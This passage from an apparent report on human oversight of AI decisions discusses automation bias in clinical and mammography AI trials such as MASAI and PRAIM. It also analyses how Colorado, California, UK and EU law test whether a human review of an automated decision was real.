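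Newer models strengthen the objection. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) lists reports of models outperforming physicians in diagnosis, treatment recommendations and the management of chronic diseases such as diabetes. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) accepts that on complex reasoning tasks AI alone can do better than people using it, but notes that these tasks do not cover the breadth or depth of clinical practice. In a clinic, somebody has to obtain the facts that a vignette supplies. In three of the 12 patient safety reports during Penda's first study, the tool could not have helped because the clinician had not recorded the necessary details or the patient had left early.

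Doctors need help telling good advice from bad. These results do not justify telling them to accept every recommendation, because they could then not catch errors like those Qazi and colleagues planted. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) found that physicians both trusted wrong outputs and distrusted correct ones, but made fewer of these mistakes with a system that showed a checkable record of the tools it had used than with an ordinary reasoning model.

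### The argument that oversight is symbolic

Some doctors argue that human review cannot carry the responsibility that hospitals and developers place on it. In a Viewpoint in *The Lancet* on 6 June 2026, Abulibdeh and colleagues called it "symbolic reassurance" more than real protection. *Who's really in the loop?* (Pakenham-Walsh, 2026) summarises their three reasons. AI can spread existing inequalities on a scale reviewers cannot match. A single reviewer may not notice harm to people who belong to several disadvantaged groups. Clinicians often lack the time and freedom to question an output, particularly in poorer countries, where they have very many patients.

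The résumé experiment supports the second reason from outside medicine, because nobody could have seen the discrimination by looking at one recommendation. The third reason is harder to assess from experiments. Chanda's doctors kept a right answer against wrong advice about 65% of the time, which is far from symbolic but leaves many errors in place. They were also taking part in a study, without the pressure of a crowded waiting room. Penda's clinicians were treating real patients, and many changed their plans after an alert, which shows that AI can usefully check busy clinicians. But neither Penda study planted wrong alerts to see who would reject them, so the studies don't show whether busy clinicians can catch the AI's mistakes.

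Toro-Tobon (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, describes the pressure on a doctor who disagrees with an AI tool. An endocrinologist examines a thyroid nodule and thinks it is a harmless cyst, but the tool flags it as highly suspicious. If she accepts the output, the patient may receive unnecessary and possibly harmful care. If she overrides it, she has to document her reasons, reassure the patient and justify not taking a biopsy, and the patient suffers if the tool is right. Agreeing is easier for her, as it is for the Home Office staff who must explain only their rejections.

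Others see more value in the clinician's role. In *Human-in-the-Loop as a Safety Guardrail*, a letter responding to a different article, Zablah, Molina and Garcia-Loureiro present human review as a protection and link it to clinical accountability. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* takes a middle position. It reports a commentary arguing that this protection depends on much the same conditions set out earlier for human oversight, such as time and authority.

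Abulibdeh and colleagues do not propose removing the clinician either. They want AI to be one input to a clinical discussion, communities to be able to suspend harmful systems, and liability to move from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy the tools. The change in liability would most directly address the endocrinologist's problem. If the hospital were liable for a reasonable override that turned out badly, she would have less reason to order a biopsy just to protect herself.

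## Mammography screening: dividing the reading between AI and radiologists

Penda's tool gives feedback on a clinician's plan. In breast screening, AI can also determine how many doctors look at an image. A mammogram is an X-ray of the breast, and European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each one. In Germany they read it independently, and if either finds something suspicious, a consensus meeting decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. In the Swedish region of Skåne, the second reader sees the first reader's assessment.

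Double reading takes a lot of work for a small gain. Screening finds cancer in only about five women in 1,000, and the second reader detects 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women, according to an analysis cited by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. Radiologists are also scarce. More than a fifth of the UK's breast radiology workforce is due to retire by 2030, the Royal College of Radiologists warned in LBC's *NHS invites first women to breast cancer screening using AI*. *Augmentation or erosion* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, finds that the evidence that AI helps is strongest for breast screening and colonoscopy.

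### How MASAI assigned the readers

Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) was the first randomised trial of AI in this kind of screening. It enrolled 105,934 women in southwest Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022. After a radiographer had taken the images, a computer randomly assigned the examination to standard double reading or to AI-supported reading. In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, which determined what happened next:

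- With a score of 1 to 7, one radiologist read the images and could see the score.
- With a score of 8 or 9, one radiologist read them, then looked again with marks on the suspicious areas.
- With a score of 10, two radiologists read them, also with the marks.

At least one radiologist read every image, and only radiologists could clear a woman or recall her. But the AI's score determined whether a second radiologist read the image too. Among the first 80,000 women, 92% of those in the AI group had a score of 9 or less and so had one reader instead of two.

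The riskiest 1% or so of women were given an extra flag, and radiologists were told to recall them unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The radiologists clearly exercised judgement in applying this instruction. They recalled 189 of the 490 flagged women, and 136 of those recalled had cancer. Recalling the other 301 as well would have increased the AI group's recalls by 35%, but some of the 301 may have had a cancer that the radiologists wrongly dismissed.

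### What the trial found

The table combines results for the whole trial from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). Interval cancers are cancers doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. They include cancers that the readers missed and cancers that grew later.

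| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |

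With AI support, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. The result for interval cancers is less certain, with a likely range from 35% fewer to 18% more in the AI group. The trial's plan allowed at most 20% more, so this is good evidence that removing most of the second readings did not make screening much worse. The difference of 82 interval cancers against 93 could easily be chance, so the headline claim of fewer missed cancers in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* goes further than the data.

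The increase in sensitivity was statistically significant, but part of it could come from overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the other additional cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and some perhaps never. The AI group had 68 in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and may never do so, compared with 45 in the control group. However, about half of that increase was in high-grade cancers, with no increase in the lowest grade, and the AI group also had 53 more invasive cancers found at screening, so overdiagnosis is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

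### One reader who expects to find nothing

The division of labour makes sense because the cancers are concentrated in the examinations with the highest AI scores. In the interim analysis by Lång and colleagues, one in 14 examinations with a score of 10 contained a detected cancer, compared with one in 212 with a score of 8 or 9 and about one in 5,000 with a score of 1 to 7. A second radiologist would have had to read 30,464 examinations in the lowest group, in which the first had found six cancers. Unlike job applicants whom software ranks below a recruiter's cut-off, the women in this group still had a radiologist read their examinations.

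That person knew the score beforehand because the researchers wanted "to take advantage of the bias introduced by AI". Radiologists should raise fewer false alarms when they know that cancer is very unlikely, and miss fewer cancers when they know that it is likely. But knowing the score also makes the AI's mistakes more dangerous. If a woman with cancer gets a score of 3, her only reader has no marks to look at and good reason to expect a normal image. People are also prone to miss what they rarely see. Most of the trial's radiologists read at least 5,000 examinations a year, and one who read only low-scoring images would find about one cancer in that time.

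Lång and colleagues argued that the AI's scores and marks had not caused harmful automation bias, because false alarms did not increase. But false alarms reveal only errors of commission. Relying too much on a low score leads to errors of omission, which appear later as interval cancers. The final results are reassuring about errors of omission on average, though the researchers warned that reliance on the AI could grow over time.

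A software update can change who gets a second reader, even if the screening programme keeps its rules the same. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a study of past screening examinations, found that the version of Transpara used in the trial gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of screen-detected cancers, while a newer version gave that score to 93.5%. The newer version seems better on screen-detected cancers, but the share of interval cancers with a score of 10 stayed at about 45%.

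### Germany's safety net

In PRAIM, a study within Germany's screening programme, radiologists who used the AI saw its "normal" labels before reading an examination, but saw its warnings only after giving their own assessment. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women screened by 119 radiologists at 12 sites. Two radiologists still read every examination. The AI, made by the Berlin company Vara, labelled 56.7% of examinations "normal" in the radiologists' worklist and classed another 1.5% as highly suspicious. If a radiologist judged one of these suspicious examinations to be unsuspicious, the "safety net" alerted her, showed the suspicious area and prompted her to reconsider.

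At least one radiologist used the AI for 260,739 of the women. The alerts in this group led to the following results:

| Stage | Examinations |
|---|---|
| AI classed the examination as highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| A radiologist had passed it and saw the alert | 2,233 |
| The radiologist changed the assessment | 1,077 |
| The woman was recalled | 541 |
| Doctors confirmed cancer | 204 |

Radiologists therefore changed their assessment after about half of the alerts, and about one alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis. Those 204 cancers were 12% of all the cancers found in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues write that screening would otherwise have missed them. That may be slightly too strong, because a second radiologist also read each examination and might have caught some. Radiologists rejected the other 1,156 alerts. Some rejections spared women needless tests and others may have left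 a cancer undetected, and only a follow-up of two to three years can show which.

After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, compared with 5.7 in the control group. They also recalled slightly fewer women in the AI group (37.4 against 38.3 per 1,000). These figures are less reliable than MASAI's because radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI. Some used the AI viewer to read the examinations labelled "normal", then switched to their old software for the rest, partly because it had better tools for difficult images. The AI group therefore contained easier cases, and the researchers had to change their planned analysis.

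The adjustment made a large difference. Before it, the AI group had 6.4 detected cancers per 1,000 women against 6.0, a much smaller gain than after it, and 44.5 recalls per 1,000 against 38.4, an increase instead of a decrease. The adjustment may well be right, since it accounted for which radiologists read the images and how the AI had classified them, and the result survived several checks. But it can correct only for differences that the researchers identified and measured, whereas MASAI's random assignment also balances the others. Some of the researchers worked for Vara.

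The results for images labelled "normal" may reflect omission errors. Radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers among 154,891 such images (0.13 per 1,000), while those in the control group found 25 among 107,164 (0.23 per 1,000). The label may have made readers less alert, but the numbers are small and the groups were not randomized, so the gap could have another cause.

### Radiologists given wrong categories

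Unlike the researchers in these studies, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) deliberately gave readers some wrong advice in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms using BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious an image looks, and showed them a category for each image that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggested category was right for the first ten images, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

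When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced did so 19.8% of the time, the moderately experienced 24.8% and the very experienced 45.5%. In *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, five radiology societies cite the experiment as evidence that even the most experienced readers are prone to automation bias.

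Experience still helped, and it may help more in other tasks. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on brain scans. When the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 23% of readings, down from 63%, while very experienced readers stayed at 63%. Each group had only 30 readings per condition, so this is weak evidence that experts are immune to automation bias.

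The harm in a clinic would probably be smaller than the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues implies. A wrong BI-RADS category does not always change a patient's care, and no patient's care depended on the answers in the experiment. Every reading came with an AI suggestion, so the experiment does not show how the radiologists would have performed without one.

Even so, its result is compatible with MASAI's. Suppose 100 women have cancer, and the AI highlights 80 of the cancers and misses 20. The figures below are invented, but their totals are close to the sensitivities in the trial.

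| | Found without AI | Found with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 80 cancers that the AI highlights | 64 | 76 |
| 20 cancers that the AI misses | 10 | 5 |
| Total | 74 | 81 |

In this example, radiologists are half as likely to find the cancers the AI misses as they would be without it, yet screening finds seven more cancers overall. Screening improves because the AI is usually right, not because the radiologists are good at correcting it. A trial that reports only the total number of cancers found cannot rule out that radiologists have become worse at finding the ones the AI misses. If the AI began to miss more cancers, for example on images from a new type of machine, the radiologists would be less able to make up for it than they were before the AI was introduced.

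The order of work can limit the damage. MASAI's radiologists looked at each image before they saw the AI's marks, although they already knew its score. PRAIM's radiologists saw an alert only after giving their own assessment. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that radiologists in the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD did not see the AI's results, and that a high AI score sent an examination to the consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had found it suspicious. Eisemann and colleagues report that one radiologist plus the AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists and recalled 4% fewer women. The AI can therefore add information without influencing a radiologist's first look.

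### Removing the reader from low-risk images

If radiologists find so few cancers in the lowest-scoring images, a programme could leave those images to the AI. The AITIC trial tested this with 31,301 women in Córdoba, Spain, and its results were reported in March 2026. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that radiologists read only about a third of the examinations under the AI strategy. The AI classed the rest as normal without a human reader. Every examination also went through standard double reading in parallel, so no woman relied on the AI alone.

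According to the abstract on cancer.fr, the AI strategy reduced workload by 63.6% and raised the detection rate by 15.2%, to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 6.3. Recalls rose by 14.8%, which exceeded the trial's limit. The AI strategy recalled none of the women whose images went unread, so the extra recalls came from images that radiologists read with AI support. Both recalls and detection rose in ordinary mammography but stayed stable in tomosynthesis, which produces three-dimensional images.

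*AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study* simulated such a programme on 99,489 past examinations in Norway. Leaving examinations scored 1 to 5 unread would have cut the number of images to read by 55.4% and missed 15 of the 688 cancers that screening had found. Also leaving those scored 6 or 7 unread would have cut the number by 70.8% and missed 21 cancers. In MASAI's interim analysis, leaving examinations scored 1 to 7 unread would have missed six of 244 cancers. The shares of cancers missed, about 2% to 3%, exclude any that the human readers also overlooked.

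Leaving the images that the AI labels normal unread by radiologists can still be worthwhile. In PRAIM's AI group, radiologists recalled 1,905 women whose images the AI had labelled normal, and 20 of them had cancer. Without a human reader, those 20 would have been diagnosed later, while the other 1,885 would have avoided a false alarm. When Eisemann and colleagues simulated this, recalls were 15% lower than in the control group and detection was still 16.7% higher. But nobody can correct the AI's mistakes on images that go unread. A person would have to oversee the system as a whole, by choosing the threshold and checking which women later develop cancer.

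A radiologist may also have information that the AI lacks. In MASAI, 114 of the 440 recalls among women with scores of 1 to 9 followed symptoms the women had reported, such as a lump. If radiologists stop reading low-risk images, the programme needs another way to act on such reports.

Britain is more cautious. Its EDITH trial has started inviting women and plans to include about 660,000 at about 30 centres. A specialist will still see every scan, according to NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*. The trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), describes three groups. One has standard double reading. In another, a single expert reads the images and then the AI looks for cancers. In the third, the AI goes first and its result determines whether one or two experts read the images,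 much as in MASAI, but a very high score always sends them to arbitration, where they get further human review. The trial will also record how readers' performance varies with experience, time on task and batch length, which should help to show when they become less reliable.

### Whether radiologists lose skill

Radiologists who rely on AI for years may become worse at reading without it. The clearest evidence of this risk is from colonoscopy. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In procedures done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. This was a before-and-after comparison over a few months, so a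 change in patients or workload could explain some of the fall.

The MASAI trial offers a rough check on whether using AI quickly erodes radiologists' skill at reading mammograms, because the same radiologists read for both groups. Before each session they rolled a die to decide which group's images to read. If their skill had quickly eroded, their results without AI should have been worse, which would also have made the AI look better than it was. But they found 5.0 cancers per 1,000 women in the control group, compared with the programme's usual rate of about 5 before the trial. Their skill does not seem to have dropped sharply during the trial's 20 months of screening, although most of them were experienced and they kept reading without AI about half the time.

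Trainees may be more vulnerable to the AI's influence. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, a 2026 study, radiology residents reassessed mammograms after seeing an AI's output. When they changed their confidence but not their rating, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. MASAI allowed only radiologists with more than two years' experience to read alone. According to Lund University, many Swedish regions have already started using AI-supported screening. New radiologists there will have to gain that experience with far fewer double readings to learn from.

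## Legal tests of human review in Colorado, the United Kingdom and the European Union

A regulator who wants to know whether a recruiter really reviewed a rejected application has to judge from what the recruiter read, how much time she had and what she was free to change. The regulator has no count of the recruiter's mistakes, whereas MASAI could follow women for two years and count the cancers that radiologists had missed. Lawmakers in Colorado, California, the UK and the EU have each written tests for whether a human review was real. The tests differ in what they require of the reviewer and in who has to prove that the review took place.

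Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which became law on 14 May 2026, replaces a 2024 law that the state never put into practice. It covers decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services. It regulates "automated decision-making technology" (ADMT), which it defines as technology that processes personal data and produces an output that people use to make, guide or assist a decision about someone. The definition excludes calculators, spreadsheets without machine learning, and tools that only summarise or organise information for a human reader.

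### When an output materially influences a decision

The law's main duties apply only if the technology "materially influences" a decision. This means its output must be a "non-de minimis" (more than trivial) factor in the decision and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people, recommending an action or narrowing the options. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses do not count.

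Suppose a loan applicant has a score of 590 and no income. The loan officer looks at the score, so it may have been a factor, but if she refuses everyone without an income, it arguably did not affect the outcome. However, the law does not set a strict test of whether the outcome would have been different without the score. It lists scoring and recommending among the ways an output can affect an outcome, along with anything else that meaningfully alters how somebody makes the decision.

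Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) explains that an organisation is not exempt from the law just because a person checks each output. The law firm expects the law to cover most uses in practice, since an organisation has little reason to buy a tool whose output makes no difference to its decisions.

An organisation covered by the law must tell people beforehand that it uses the technology. If the decision goes against someone, the organisation has 30 days to explain the decision and the technology's role in it. The person can then correct wrong data and ask for a human review. None of these duties apply if the output had no material influence on the decision.

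Material influence also affects the liability of developers such as Workday. In a discrimination case under Colorado law, a developer is liable only if its customer used the product as intended and the product materially influenced the decision. The court then divides fault between developer and customer, and neither can use a contract to pass on liability for its own discrimination.

The law would give much less protection to the patients in the insurance and screening cases, because most of it does not apply to medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration oversees or to organisations covered by the federal health privacy law, except when those organisations act as employers.

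### The hiring manager who saw the score

On 19 November 2026 the Colorado Department of Law adopted rules on who must prove material influence. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) quotes Rule 6.2, under which the state presumes that a score, rank or recommendation influenced a decision if the organisation reviewed it before or during the decision. *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (Barnes & Thornburg, 2026) lists two other triggers for the presumption: using the output to filter the information people consider, and using it to decide without meaningful human involvement.

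The organisation can rebut the presumption with evidence about the person who decided. According to Staney, it can show that this person:

- independently reviewed or analysed substantial information other than the output
- had the time reasonably necessary to do so
- had the authority to carry out their own review
- had the relevant expertise.

The rules give the example of a hiring manager who reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and looks at their AI scores. The presumption applies because the manager saw the scores, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of the review. A manager who hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else cannot rebut the presumption.

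Suppose both managers hire the same woman, whom the software scored 91 out of 100. The first manager has notes from five interviews and five marked work samples, of which hers is the best. The second has only the list. Because both agreed with the software, an auditor could tell them apart only by what they had done before choosing.

The first manager's evidence may cover only part of the process. If the software picked those five candidates from 300 applicants, the interviews are not evidence of how anyone treated the other 295. Barnes & Thornburg describe a similar case, in which a manager mainly interviews the highest-scoring of several hundred applicants, and conclude that the rankings may have materially influenced the outcome. The law gives rights to each person who receives an unfavourable decision, so the employer would need separate evidence about the 295 or would have to accept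 that the law covers their rejections.

A thorough review also does not prove that the score had no effect. A manager could read every work sample and still be swayed by the score, as the pathologists were by the AI's estimates. The employer mostly has to prove that the review was good, which is easier to document than how the score affected the manager's thinking.

Employers have to give notice before they use the technology, when they cannot yet know whether the manager will do a proper review. A cautious employer will give notice anyway, which is easy because a prominent public notice is enough.

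### How the presumption changed between August and November

The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), issued in August, asked the public to choose between two standards. Both contained the same presumption, which applied if the output concerned the individual, the decision-maker had seen the output or worked from data the AI system had screened, and the decision was consistent with the output.

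The standards differed in how an organisation could show that an output was negligible. Under Standard 1, an output was negligible only if its impact was "trifling, trivial, or incidental". An organisation could rebut the presumption by showing, for example, that the decision-maker had recorded a judgement before the output was available. Under Standard 2, even an output with some weight could be negligible if other factors played a significantly larger role. The organisation then had to show an independent review of substantial information, a decision consistent with that information, and a decision-maker with enough authority and understanding.

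Standard 1 called for better evidence of influence. If a manager writes down her choice before seeing the score, anyone can check whether she changed it afterward. Standard 2 is closer to a test of human oversight because it depends on whether the person was able to reach a different result.

The Department chose Standard 2 in its draft of 6 October and kept all three conditions. A law firm's summary on Mondaq (2026) lists further questions the draft made relevant, such as whether internal instructions tell staff to treat the output as authoritative, and whether the system uses data that the decision-maker could not reasonably review. In the draft's example about promotion, the presumption applied to a tool that scores candidates even if the manager interviewed all of them and read their files, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026).

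The adopted version seems to have dropped the condition that the decision be consistent with the output. Neither the passages Staney quotes nor Barnes & Thornburg's list of triggers includes it, and the hiring example depends only on the manager having seen the score. A decision that contradicts the output still counts in the organisation's favour, but the organisation has to produce the evidence.

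Consistency was a poor sign of influence. If a manager and a system judge applicants independently and each is right 80% of the time on a yes/no question, they agree in 68% of cases, because both are right in 64% and both are wrong in 4%. The experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues showed that disagreement can be misleading too.

The main business objection to the October draft was based on the first of these problems. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) argued that the presumption confused correlation with causation. A trained reviewer who independently reached the same conclusion as the software would trigger the presumption, so a more accurate tool would trigger it more often. Crenshaw wanted the Department to replace the consistency test with the factors it already accepted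 as rebuttal evidence. If the Department did remove the condition and keep the rest, it broadened the presumption, the opposite of what the Chamber wanted.

Crenshaw is right that a manager's agreement with a recommendation doesn't prove that the recommendation influenced the decision. But a presumption only settles who has to bring evidence, and the employer knows what its manager read, while a rejected applicant has no way of finding out. Germany's Federal Court of Justice dealt with the same imbalance through its presumption about SCHUFA scores.

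### The later right to a human review

The presumption concerns the original decision. Colorado's law also gives people a right to have someone review a materially influenced decision that goes against them, and a separate test applies when they ask for that review.

The law defines "meaningful human review" as review by someone who has the authority to approve, modify or override the decision and has been trained in how to review it. The reviewer must consider the relevant primary evidence that is available, such as the application itself. She must also have enough information to understand the output's purpose and limitations, the kinds of data behind it and the main factors that produced it, though the organisation need not reveal source code or other trade secrets. She must not "default to the system output".

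That last requirement comes close to naming automation bias, but it is the hardest to check, because a high agreement rate does not prove that a reviewer deferred to the software. An investigator can more easily find out whether the reviewer opened the application and had been trained. The definition also does not cover time or incentives, two of the conditions for effective oversight discussed earlier. The October draft partly addressed incentives by requiring organisations to protect reviewers from steering and retaliation.

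Under the adopted rules, the organisation has 10 days to confirm a request and 45 days to finish the review. Staney quotes the rules as saying that AI "may not assist" in the review. The October draft was a little more lenient because it allowed reviewers to use tools that only summarise, organise or present information.

Organisations must offer a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", which greatly limits the right. The October draft listed factors for judging this, such as the size of the harm, whether it is reversible, the organisation's size, the cost of another review and the availability of reviewers. It presumed that a review was reasonable after a severe and irreversible denial of a basic need such as food, shelter or required medical care. That presumption would not help most rejected job applicants.

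Cost could be a serious argument for refusing human review in high-volume hiring. An employer might receive 10,000 applications for 100 places. If 5% of the 9,900 rejected applicants ask for a review and each review takes half an hour, the employer needs about 248 hours, or six weeks of one person's work. That is probably reasonable for a large company, but less clearly so for a small charity with one recruiter. The National Law Review (2026) reports that under the adopted rules a company that refuses a review because of cost must support its refusal with specific evidence, so the burden of proof is again on the organisation.

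The right to correct data is narrower than the right to review. A borrower can have a wrongly recorded late payment corrected, but the law does not require a lender to correct the score or prediction itself. If the borrower thinks the system gives late payments too much weight, the only remedy under this law is to persuade a human reviewer.

### The start date and the court order

The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to decisions made from that day. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, and it gives rejected applicants no new right to sue. Until 2030, the attorney general must give an organisation 60 days to fix any fixable violation before taking action, unless the organisation broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the work in the 2026–27 financial year, assuming it would need another 0.4 of a full-time employee.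 With so few resources, investigators will have to rely heavily on organisations' own records, which is a practical argument for putting the burden of proof on them.

A court order is also delaying enforcement. In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over the 2024 law, and the US Justice Department joined the case. On 27 April a federal magistrate judge granted a delay that both xAI and the state had requested, according to Colorado Politics' *Colorado’s unprecedented AI law can’t be enforced yet, judge rules* (2026). The order anticipated a replacement law. It gives xAI 28 days after the rules are adopted to ask for an injunction, according to the National Law Review's *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026).

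Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) confirms that the order applies to the new law. The attorney general cannot enforce the law until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's motion. Counting from 19 November, xAI has until 17 December to file the motion, though it may decide not to. Organisations will still have duties under the law from 1 January, but for now the attorney general, the only authority that could penalise them, cannot do so.

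The new law gives xAI fewer grounds for a legal challenge. xAI's original complaint was mainly about provisions on algorithmic discrimination, which it said would force developers to change their models' outputs to fit the state's views. The replacement leaves discrimination to existing laws and concentrates on notices, records and review. xAI could still object to the disclosures the new law requires.

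### Cost and vagueness

Crenshaw also points out that the Department published no quantitative estimate of the costs to businesses, and asks for at least 12 months between the final rules and the first obligations. The Department had said that it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw replied that this statement is not binding and that the Department gave no examples. AFSA, a financial services association, also asked for considerably more time in its *Comment Letter Colorado ADMT Proposed Rules 9.4.2026* (2026), and argued that parts of the proposal exceeded the Department's powers.

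The time needed to prove human review likely depends on which applicants an employer wants to prove it for. Suppose a company hires 200 people a year, with 300 applicants and five finalists for each job. Spending ten minutes writing notes on each finalist would take about 167 hours a year. Spending two minutes on each of the 60,000 applicants would take 2,000 hours, about one full-time post. Most such companies would do better to accept that the law covers their early rejections and give the notices and explanations it requires.

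The complaint about vagueness has some merit, since neither "substantial information" nor "significantly larger role" has a numerical threshold. In *Comments on Colorado ADMT Rulemaking* (2026), the technology industry association CCIA objected that any more than negligible output could count, which it called a much lower threshold than California's. Standard 2 has since narrowed that gap by letting an organisation show that other information mattered significantly more.

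In its *Comment Letter Colorado ADMT Draft Rules September 3 2026* (2026), SIFMA, a securities industry group, asked the Department to recognise that software does not materially influence a decision when it only selects cases for human review. That seems reasonable if the reviewer starts afresh. But if software approves 700 loan applications and sends 300 to an officer, she knows that it did not approve any of the 300. She may read them more suspiciously than she would have read the other 700, even if her screen shows no score.

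Crenshaw argued that a tool which only applies a cut-off chosen by people should fall outside the law. Judge Lin and the ICO also distinguished fixed rules from software that evaluates people. The October draft partly adopted Crenshaw's position by accepting a consistently applied threshold as evidence against material influence. This makes sense for a rule that every applicant needs a nursing licence, but less sense for a cut-off of 600 points on a score produced by a model, because the model's scores still determine who falls below the cut-off that people chose.

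### Human involvement in California and the UK

California's privacy regulations on automated decision-making technology (ADMT) start on the same day as Colorado's law, but *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that they apply only if a business uses the output to make a significant decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. The regulations also exempt many smaller businesses, whereas Colorado's law has no size limit and includes non-profits.

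These three requirements resemble the evidence that Colorado accepts. The manager who interviews all five finalists would probably meet them, so her decision would fall outside California's rules. Colorado presumes that a score mattered if someone saw it, and her employer would have to rebut that presumption. California has no such presumption, though in practice a business that relies on human involvement will need records to show it. Where California's rules apply, the business must usually let people opt out of the automated process or appeal to a person who can overturn the decision.

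As introduced in 2026, California's bill SB 947 barred employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss workers, and required a person to corroborate the system's output independently. A warehouse manager could not dismiss a packer just because software had flagged her as slow. He would have to look for other evidence, and might find that her scanner had been broken for a week. This requires more than a right to override, because a manager with full authority to overrule the software could still have only its figure to go on. The employer would also need evidence from outside the system to defend the dismissal.

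The UK's test is closer to California's privacy rules than to Colorado's law. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in UK law with provisions that have been in force since February 2026. They treat a significant decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing human involvement must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. An organisation may take most such decisions if it tells people about them and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

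The Act does not list what a meaningful reviewer must do, although ministers can make regulations on this. In its recruitment report, the ICO looked for a person who weighs the individual candidate's case and can change the outcome. The organisation bears the burden, because UK data protection law requires it to be able to show that it complies. Unlike in Colorado, a manager having seen a score does not create a presumption against the organisation.

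The Colorado and UK tests differ but would often give the same result for the 300 applicants. In the UK, the manager who interviews five people and glances at the rest has made five human decisions, and the other 295 decisions are probably solely automated. In Colorado, the employer can probably rebut the presumption for the five but not for the 295.

If a manager reads every file carefully but gives the score a lot of weight, the UK would probably treat this as meaningful human involvement, so the safeguards for automated decisions would not apply. Colorado's law would apply, because it covers decisions that software has materially influenced, even when a person is closely involved. Under the EU's version of Article 22, the score itself may be a decision if the manager draws strongly on it, as in the SCHUFA case.

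### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates a system before anyone uses it to make a decision. Its list of high-risk uses includes filtering job applications and assessing people's creditworthiness. A developer can argue that a listed system is not high-risk because it does not materially influence the outcome of decisions, a test worded very similarly to Colorado's. But this exception never applies to systems that profile people, as software that ranks applicants or scores borrowers normally does.

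Article 14 requires the developer to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

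Article 14 lets a regulator address problems that the other tests would reach only indirectly. If a loan officer's screen opens with "decline" already ticked, the UK's test would be whether she was meaningfully involved in a particular refusal. Under Article 14, a regulator could ask whether the developer should have designed the screen that way, without having to show that the tick changed anyone's decision. The developer must document its oversight measures and, if the authorities ask, show that the system meets the requirements.

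Reviewers who can override a system may still fail to do so when it is wrong. A bank could buy well-designed software and train its staff, yet give them so many files that they approve every recommendation. The duty to provide "support" might cover such workloads, but the Act sets no minimum time for a review.

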